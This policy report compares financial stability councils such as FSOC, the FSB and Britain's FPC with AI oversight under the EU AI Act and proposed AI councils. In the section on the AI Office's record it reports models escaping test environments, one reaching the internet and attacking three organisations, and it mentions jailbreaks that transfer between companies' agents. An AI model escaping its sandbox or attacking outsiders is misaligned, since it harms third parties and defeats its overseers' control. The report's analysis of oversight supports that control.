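The agencies responded much faster than Congress. GAO had found that the Federal Reserve and the Office of Financial Research were both developing ways to monitor systemic risk without coordinating properly. FSOC's Systemic Risk Committee, where agency staff discuss new threats, relied on its participants' expert opinions and made little use of either body's work. By the end of 2017 both had presented their monitoring to the committee, and in April 2018 they agreed on common goals. GAO closed all four of its recommendations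 to them as implemented. But it had mainly confirmed that the meetings took place, which is much easier than checking whether the committee now notices risks it would have missed. In 2022 FSOC described only half of the problem that soon brought down SVB.

In its 2015 assessment of the American financial system, the International Monetary Fund recommended giving every agency on the council an explicit financial stability mandate. The SEC would then have had to consider runs on money market funds as part of its own job, regardless of FSOC's position. The law professor Hilary Allen similarly argued that year, in *Putting the "Financial Stability" in Financial Stability Oversight Council*, that agency heads with other missions are poorly placed to put stability first.

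### How the ESRB and the FSB judged themselves

*Building on a Decade of Success* (ESRB, 2024), published in December 2024 by the ESRB's High-Level Group, concluded that the board was fulfilling its mandate and was the body best placed to monitor risks across the EU's whole financial system. Olli Rehn, governor of Finland's central bank and first vice-chair of the ESRB, led the group. The report also proposed a more holistic assessment of risk, which would mean studying how problems spread between banks, funds and insurers instead of examining each sector separately.

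This verdict is more favourable than the compliance record, but the two are compatible. The ESRB's mandate is to identify risks, warn and recommend, so it can fulfil the mandate even when the European Commission turns down most of its advice on money market funds. Fulfilling the mandate does not necessarily make Europe safer, and a group led by the board's own vice-chair was not the obvious choice to press the question.

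The FSB was more critical of its members. South Africa, which led the G20 in 2025, requested a review of how the FSB monitors reforms, amid concern that governments were losing interest in the reforms. Randal Quarles, who had chaired the FSB while he was a vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, led the review with four serving officials. One of them, Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, also chaired the FSB committee that oversees the monitoring.

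The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Quarles's interim report, describes a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Countries have made the most progress on banks and derivatives, but the latest global rules on bank capital remain incomplete after nearly two decades, and some countries still lack the means to fund a failing bank through resolution. The countries that have not finished the derivatives reforms account for little of the market, but they have almost stopped making progress. The number of members with comprehensive rules for reporting trades did not rise in five years.

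The most telling case is investment funds, where regulators mostly adopted rules that fitted the FSB's advice but the funds carried on much as before. After the FSB issued recommendations on withdrawals in 2017, the International Organization of Securities Commissions checked 14 jurisdictions with over 92 percent of the world's fund assets. It rated seven of them fully consistent with all ten of the recommendations it examined. Yet the FSB found that the design of the funds had not changed significantly, and it issued revised recommendations in 2023.

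Some of the FSB's evidence also comes from governments assessing themselves. In 2022 every member, including the United States, reported that it had a complete framework for macroprudential oversight, although GAO was still asking Congress to repair the American one.

The interim report left the reasons for slow implementation to a second report, which was to assess the FSB's monitoring tools and recommend improvements. The FSB published the second report in October 2026 (Bank of Japan, 2026). The following month, Wood reported in *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the FSB's John Schindler, that China and the EU were among the jurisdictions with a failing grade on backstops for banks.

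Scholars have long debated how much the lack of legal force matters. Chris Brummer argues in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* that international financial standards bind governments more than their legal status suggests, because a country that ignores them can lose its reputation and the confidence of investors. This argument fits the list of global banks quite well but investment funds less well, since few foreign investors will punish a country for the withdrawal terms of its domestic funds.

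### The Office of Financial Research and missing data

The Office of Financial Research gives FSOC a source of data besides its own members, and it can subpoena a financial company that refuses to supply data. The director must first find in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's primary regulator, and the office must check whether another regulator already has the information. These conditions spare companies duplicate requests but slow the office's collection of new data. The office appears never to have used the subpoena power.

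The repo market illustrates the delay. In a repo, a borrower sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Hedge funds use repos to buy far more government bonds than their own money would pay for, and in March 2020 some of them had to sell quickly. Since 2019 the office has collected daily data on repos that pass through a central clearing house. But hedge funds borrow much of their money directly from dealers, and regulators had little data on those loans. The office ran a pilot data collection with nine dealers in 2022 and adopted a permanent reporting rule in May 2024. The largest dealers began reporting that December and other large firms in April 2025, more than five years after the March 2020 sell-off.

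The levy that pays for the office does not protect it from a Treasury Secretary or a Congress that wants it smaller. The office's director sets its budget in consultation with the Secretary, so its size has varied with the administration. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to cut its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill.

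The FSB has no equivalent office. Legal barriers stop regulators from sharing much of the derivatives data they already collect, especially between countries. Andrew Bailey chairs a task force that is working on missing data about nonbanks, starting with borrowing by investors in government bonds, according to Finadium's *FSB publishes final policy recommendations on NBFI leverage risks*. So in July 2025, when the FSB published its recommendations for limiting this borrowing, it was still working out how to measure it.

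### The Financial Policy Committee, which can give orders

Britain gave its council, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), binding power, and Parliament put it on a statutory footing in 2013. The Bank's Governor chairs it. The other voting members are four deputy governors, another senior Bank official, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outside experts. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

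The FPC can make recommendations to anybody. The two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), must comply or explain why not, much like the recipients of an ESRB recommendation. But the FPC can also issue directions that they must obey. It can do this only with tools that Parliament has approved, including limits on bank borrowing, extra capital against particular kinds of lending and limits on mortgages. The FPC sets the countercyclical capital buffer for British banks itself.

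The FPC has used directions sparingly. In 2015 it directed the PRA to impose a minimum ratio of capital to total exposures on the largest banks. Its best-known mortgage measure, issued in June 2014, was only a recommendation that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up at most 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages. The limit took effect that October. Germany, by contrast, was still explaining why it had no mortgage cap two years after the ESRB asked for one.

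The FPC could not yet issue directions on mortgages in 2014, so the threat of one is unlikely to explain why regulators applied the limit. The committee was also largely advising its own colleagues, since the PRA was part of the Bank and its chief executive sat on the FPC. The ESRB's members often do the same. The clearer difference from the ESRB is that British regulators could apply this limit themselves, while some governments the ESRB advised needed a new law.

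### Pension funds in September 2022

Many British pension schemes have promised payments decades ahead. When interest rates fall, those promises cost more in today's money, so schemes buy long-term government bonds, which gain value when rates fall. Many schemes borrowed through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds so that they could buy enough of these bonds and still own shares.

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million of its own and borrows £200 million to buy £300 million of bonds. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds may lose about 20 percent, or £60 million. That leaves the fund with £40 million of its own money against a £200 million loan, so its lenders want more collateral. The pension schemes are no poorer overall, because the value of the pensions they owe has also fallen. But the fund needs cash within days. If the schemes cannot supply it, the fund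 has to sell bonds, which pushes their price down further and puts other LDI funds in the same position.

Forced selling of bonds began after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Long-term rates rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds between 28 September and 14 October to stop the selling.

The FPC could not have ordered the funds to borrow less. The Pensions Regulator supervises pension schemes, and the FPC can neither direct it nor require an explanation from it. Most of the LDI funds shared by several schemes were based in Ireland and Luxembourg and regulated there. The FCA supervised many of the British managers who ran the funds, but Parliament had not given the FPC the power to direct the FCA on the funds' borrowing.

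More power might not have been enough, though. In 2018 the FPC examined the risk and found that the largest schemes and funds could cope with an immediate rise of one percentage point in interest rates. If it could have set a binding minimum then, it might well have chosen that figure, which would have been too low.

Within weeks of the crisis, Irish and Luxembourg regulators, who are outside the FPC's reach, told funds to keep larger reserves. In April 2024 they formally required sterling LDI funds to withstand a rise of three percentage points in yields. The FPC had recommended a minimum of 2.5 points in March 2023. It also said then that the Pensions Regulator should have to take financial stability into account, which is close to what the IMF had advised for FSOC's members eight years earlier.

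### Why so little follows from the councils' advice

The usual explanations are that members protect their own agencies, politicians lead the council, companies sue, data are poor, and nobody gets credit for preventing a crisis. Each has some support, but they apply to different cases.

Litigation is the weakest of these explanations. FSOC appears to have stopped opening reviews of companies more than a year before the MetLife ruling, though the lawsuit itself may have made it cautious. The FSB and the ESRB cannot be sued over FSOC's designations, yet their advice is often ignored too.

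Political leadership explains FSOC's swings better than it explains the council's general lack of results. FSOC designated no firms even under Yellen, who had made designation easier, and the ESRB struggles to get results even though a central banker chairs it.

Regulators often do not know who has borrowed what among hedge funds and other nonbanks, so poor data are a problem there. They are much less of a problem in cases such as money market funds and SVB, where the councils or their members already had the figures.

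There is better evidence that members protect their own agencies. FSOC mostly designated insurers, whose state regulators have no vote on the council, and did not designate asset managers, whose regulator, the SEC, has a vote. Designating the market utilities took no authority from any member. FSOC did press the SEC on money market funds, but the SEC's own chairman wanted that pressure. This pattern rests on very few decisions, and the asset managers also had good arguments against designation.

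Regulators get no credit for preventing a crisis, and this is the only explanation that covers all three councils and the FPC. The list of global banks followed the 2008 crisis, the second round of American money market fund reforms followed March 2020, and the LDI rules followed September 2022. The FSB reports that implementation has slowed as the 2008 crisis has receded. But a crisis also teaches regulators what the danger is, so they might act afterwards even if they cared nothing about credit. The British mortgage limit also shows that regulators sometimes act before a crisis, at least when the people who see the risk can write the rule.

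### Whether councils blur responsibility

Some critics think a council can do harm. If ten agencies share responsibility for the system, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem, and afterwards nobody is clearly to blame. Britain had some experience of this before 2008, when the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority divided responsibility for financial stability. A parliamentary committee found that it was not clear who was in charge when depositors ran on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007. Britain later abolished the Financial Services Authority and gave the Bank the leading role.

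FSOC's defenders can reply that Congress left its members' existing duties in place. After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve blamed its own supervisors, and nobody seriously argued that FSOC's existence excused them. GAO also found that the council's Systemic Risk Committee had improved cooperation between agencies. Without a council, the gaps between regulators would still exist, and anyone would be less likely to discuss them.

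The criticism is stronger when no single agency is responsible for a job, such as comparing mid-sized banks, which nobody did before SVB failed. The IMF had suggested a partial remedy in 2015, advising the council to publish specific follow-up actions for each threat in its annual report. If the council had used its 2022 report to assign the comparison to one agency and set a deadline, Congress would at least have known which agency to ask about it.

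## The European AI Act, where designation and alerts already apply to AI models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for the most capable AI models. The Act also contains tools much like those of the financial councils, and it is the closest thing so far to a trial of their methods on AI. The Commission can designate a model, a panel of scientists can send a formal alert about one, and a board of national representatives gives advice.

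However, the Act defines "systemic risk" as a large-scale danger to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that enabled amateurs to make a biological weapon would count, even if no failure spread from one company to another. In finance, by contrast, the risk lies mostly in the links between firms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites other scholars who find the Act's approach closer to microprudential than macroprudential supervision, since it looks at models one at a time.

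### How a model comes to be classified

Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers).

Developers can estimate this figure before they start. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, then multiply by six. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

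6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than a third below the threshold.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to report a model that doesn't exist yet. The company can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The developer therefore has to justify an exemption, whereas FSOC had to build the case against MetLife itself, which took seventeen months.

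The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on tests of ability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
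- the number of registered end users

A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

Once a model is classified, Article 55 also requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers can read these duties in advance, while MetLife faced rules that the Federal Reserve had not yet written.

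### The scientific panel's alert

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after it invited applications. The 60 members serve for two years and include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel. Most members work in universities, and none may work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The financial councils, by contrast, consist mainly of the heads of the agencies that have to act.

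Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on either of two grounds, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

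1. A majority of all members, 31 out of 60, votes for the alert, which must give the relevant facts and reasons.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has a complete alert.
3. The office either informs the AI Board of member states and uses its powers, or closes the alert.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below the threshold even if it could break into bank networks unaided. If the panel learned of this ability, an alert could prompt the AI Office to demand the developer's test results, run its own tests and have the Commission designate the model.

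The panel is less independent than its membership suggests. The AI Office helps provide its secretariat, much as the ECB does for the ESRB. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but under the regulation they are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. If the panel needs confidential information from a developer, a third of its members must support the request, and the office can still refuse.

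The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses such a request, but not when it closes an alert. By contrast, a government that rejects an ESRB recommendation must explain why. The regulation also does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts, so the AI Office could close one without the public knowing.

### What the AI Office can do with an alert

An alert has a great advantage over an ESRB warning because its recipient has power over the companies concerned. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that these powers include access to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to obey the rules or reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer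 up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

The FSB had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill to learn about Mythos, but the Commission can fine a developer that withholds information or gives false answers.

But the alert system depends on the Commission's willingness to act. The Commission rejected or postponed nearly all the ESRB's advice on money market funds. It also promotes the European AI industry, so it has reasons to be lenient with developers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation.

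The powers are also new. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not delay these powers. It postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as running power grids. Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing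 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the ban.

The AI Office's work may extend further beyond models to finished products. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, comments on draft rules for cases the office brings over AI systems.

### The AI Board

The AI Board looks more like a financial council than the panel does, because it brings together governments, with one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It can give an opinion on an alert, but it cannot designate a model or stop the AI Office from acting. Nobody has to follow the Board's advice or explain a decision not to follow it.

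The AI Board's latest meeting, on 18 November 2026, covered new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members also discussed the spread of AI in industry, support for smaller companies and road tests of self-driving vehicles. This broad agenda limits the time the Board has to look for dangers. The Board also endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired the November meeting because it held the EU Council's presidency, which passes to another country every six months. The longer term should give the Board more continuity.

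### The record so far

| Part of the system | Public record up to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notifications from developers | No list found |
| Designations below the threshold | None found |
| Scientific panel | 60 members since 1 June; special meeting on 9 October |
| Qualified alerts | None found |
| Requests for information | First round on 24 August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
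| Formal investigations | None confirmed; two reportedly in preparation |
| Orders and fines | None found |

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public. The AI Office evidently has a working idea of which models belong on it, because its first formal requests, sent in August, asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders can't check those classifications, whereas anyone can read the FSB's list of banks and recalculate the scores.

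The first real test came from two companies' own experiments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss such losses of control. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry into both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had sent them requests for information because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

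The panel helped write the questions. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office therefore used the panel's expertise without an alert. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant to act, but the office would also be most likely to close the alert then.

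Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute that the Act covers them. The exemption makes sense for ordinary software, which can't harm outsiders before release, but less so for a model that can attack a real company during a test. If the lawyers are right, the regulator couldn't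 use its large fines or its access to source code to deal with such incidents, even after an alert from the panel.

Staffing is another constraint. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). FSOC has 36, but it can draw on the thousands of supervisors who work for its members, while the AI Office has to build up much of that expertise itself. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites outside experts to a workshop on how to evaluate AI models with systemic risk, so the office is evidently still developing its methods.

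Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. But the office sent formal questions within three weeks of getting its powers. It is still unknown whether it will order a developer to do something the developer resists.

### Small models in important places

Critics of the threshold point out that the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to where people use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 7 percent of the threshold. If most of Europe's electricity companies used the model to help run their networks, one hidden fault could affect all of them on the same day. The presumption would not apply, even though this kind of shared failure is much closer to what a financial regulator means by systemic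 risk.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act may overlook such models while covering expensive ones that few people rely on. They also worry that several models could fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. A rule applied to each model separately can miss this risk, just as the American regulators missed the weakness that several mid-sized banks shared before March 2023.

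The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. It can also add benchmarks or amend the Annex XIII criteria. These powers should help it keep up as more efficient training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. Lowering the threshold is a poor way to find the electricity companies' model, because a threshold low enough to include it would also include a great many harmless models.

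Individual designation suits that case better, since the Annex XIII criteria include the number of business users. The Act allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to that of the most advanced models, not just for equivalent abilities. But it defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues think this definition limits the wider criteria. A developer could make the same argument in court, and no court has yet ruled on which reading is correct.

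The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT under it. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But its user threshold would miss a model that runs inside a power company, because far fewer people would use it directly. The AI Act's high-risk rules fit that use more closely, although the 2026 amendment has postponed them until at least December 2027.

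## Proposals for AI councils and whether the financial model fits

The European Union gave one regulator power over AI models and added a panel and a board to advise it. Most other governments have done neither, and several writers and officials have proposed bodies to fill the gap, some openly modeled on financial ones. None of these proposals has become an institution. The best available test of whether the financial model fits is whether AI meets the conditions that helped the financial councils get results.

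### A stability board for AI

The plan closest to the FSB is in *The AI power paradox*, an essay by Suleyman (2023), who then ran the AI company Inflection, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. It proposes three international bodies. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would establish the facts. An arms control arrangement between the United States and China would monitor chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would look for weak points and coordinate the response when something went wrong, as the FSB does for finance. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), an outline from Bremmer's consultancy, justifies the board by arguing that AI will almost certainly spread to people who want to use it as a weapon.

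Unlike the FSB, the proposed board would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which would help make the rules and be bound by them, though states would keep the final say. It would also have clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model posted online, or to direct national authorities to do it. The FSB's members never gave it any such power over banks. A takedown might achieve little, however, because people who have downloaded a model keep their copies. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves mention that Meta's first Llama model leaked within days of its release.

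### Mehta's early warning system

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the rules for banks as well as from the councils. The proposal covers AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. These systems often run the most capable models first, and product rules mostly miss them. Mehta argues that current safety work is done one model at a time, so nobody looks for weaknesses that several developers share. For example, a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training) that works on one company's AI agent may also work on its competitors' agents.

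Warnings would pass through three sets of hands:

1. A finder, such as a company's own testers or an outside researcher, reports a dangerous ability, a sign that a model is escaping control, a security breach or a hidden fault in a model.
2. A government coordinator ranks the report by severity and checks whether other companies have the same problem.
3. One of four standing groups takes over, depending on whether the danger concerns cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance what it will do, such as isolating a network.

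FSOC's annual reports, including the 2022 passage on banks' bond losses, lack the third step.

Mehta would also make developers hold "buffers", which consist of testing, audits and restrictions instead of capital. Their size would depend mainly on a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk, which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

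Mehta works through an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It can use many tools but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a system that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model seems to fall below it. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use. Its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25, and the coordinator uses the upper figures:

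3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

This puts the model in the strictest tier, where it must also pass two other tests. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who depend on the company or have limited access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
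| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model is 412 short. With its current access, the government institute would need another 1,030 hours to close the gap, but it would need only 412 if the company let it see the model's internals. On the other test, which measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, the model scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. The company would therefore have to cut the agent off from its product systems until an independent audit, isolate it from most of the network, stop adding users and tools, and pay for more outside testing.

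All the weights and thresholds are illustrative. The formula also has a flaw found in the scores of global banks. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader, so if every company's agents became twice as autonomous, their scores would stay the same. Mehta regards this as an advantage. But Mehta also proposes tighter rules whenever the industry's total compute-at-risk rises quickly, and that total would reflect growth in computing much better than growth in autonomy. Any growth in autonomy that the total missed would have to show up in test results on dangerous abilities, which Mehta would also track.

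Finally, Mehta proposes a designation for "systemically important AI institutions", meaning developers whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI industry. It could cover major cloud companies, which FSOC cannot designate. A designated company's buffers would depend on its whole business as well as on each model.

### What could go wrong with it

Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail:

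- Developers lobby the regulator, hire its staff and shape its rules.
- The government abuses the system, for instance by demanding secret access to models or punishing companies it dislikes.
- Only large developers can afford to comply.
- Some countries stay out and attract developers who want to avoid the rules.
- Strict rules slow useful research or drive it underground.
- Developers rush to pass a milestone before the rules tighten, or hide their progress.
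- Developers improve their scores without making their models safer.

Mehta considers the last of these the most important structurally. It happened in banking, where banks chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models until the Basel Committee set a floor. Under that floor, a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. For the same purpose, Mehta wants standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach.

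Mehta's proposal gives more attention to abuse by the government than others do. Its remedies include limits on what officials may do with the data, judicial review of designations, and an expiry date after which Congress would have to renew the system. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could bring "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work for banks.

### The rival plans

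In mid-2026 the plan with the most visible support from industry was for a standards body rather than a council. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which pay for it, and is supervised by the SEC. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of operating in the United States.

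Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a comparable plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The companies wanted more predictable treatment. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

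The plan had stalled by August, when The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order but got no further. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

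Some members of Congress would rather have a government regulator. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the bill would require developers to report incidents and would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even one used only inside a company. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it has not become law.

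Others want a global institution with inspectors. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General called for a global AI watchdog that July. Rebecca Finlay argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap already exists.

The most modest plan would use FSOC itself. On 6 August, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would give the council duties concerning AI in finance. The council's AI working group had reported to members three weeks earlier, and the council and the Treasury had held four roundtables with industry, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). This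 plan avoids most of the difficulties described below because the council's members already supervise the banks that use AI, but it would not cover the companies that build the models.

### Members with power over the risk

Every financial council includes people who can order a bank to change its practices. For AI, the closest American equivalent is a group of departments that Trump brought together by executive order in June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

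This looks rather like a council with the power to designate models, but a designated model faces no binding rules. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that developers provide access voluntarily and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Mehta would give the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Neither can currently require developers to report incidents.

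Supporters of a council can point out that the government got two leading developers to withdraw or change their models in June. Its powers are scattered across departments, and a council could help them use those powers more consistently. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and they are a poor way to make a developer fix its tests or protect a model from theft. FSOC could press the SEC to write a rule for money market funds, but an American AI council would often have no member with the power to make the rule it wanted. A European council could press the AI Office.

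### Access to what happens inside companies

American banks report their deposits and bond values every quarter, but FSOC failed to recognize the combined risk before SVB collapsed. An AI council would have less information. Nguyen and colleagues write that evaluators get access only if a company agrees, and then under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Systems that a developer uses only internally are even harder to examine.

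An AI council would have far fewer companies to watch, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so a council could get most of what it needs from a handful of reports. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that tie companies' funding to access, including access to internal systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or the access. The agreements would depend on companies choosing to sign, but a law could require access, as the AI Act does.

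Information about AI capability is harder to interpret than a bank's accounts. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, which helps an auditor notice when something is missing. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such equation. The information is also more dangerous to hold. A leak from FSOC might start a run on a bank, but a leak about unreleased models' hacking abilities could help people attack many banks. Nguyen and colleagues expect any body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

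### An agreed measure of importance

The FSB's list of banks works partly because a bank can check its own score. AI has several competing measures:

| Source | What makes a model or company important | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or individual designation | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Congress, by statute |
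| June executive order | Performance on a classified cyber test | Director of the NSA |
| Mehta's proposal | Compute, autonomy and reach | Government coordinator |

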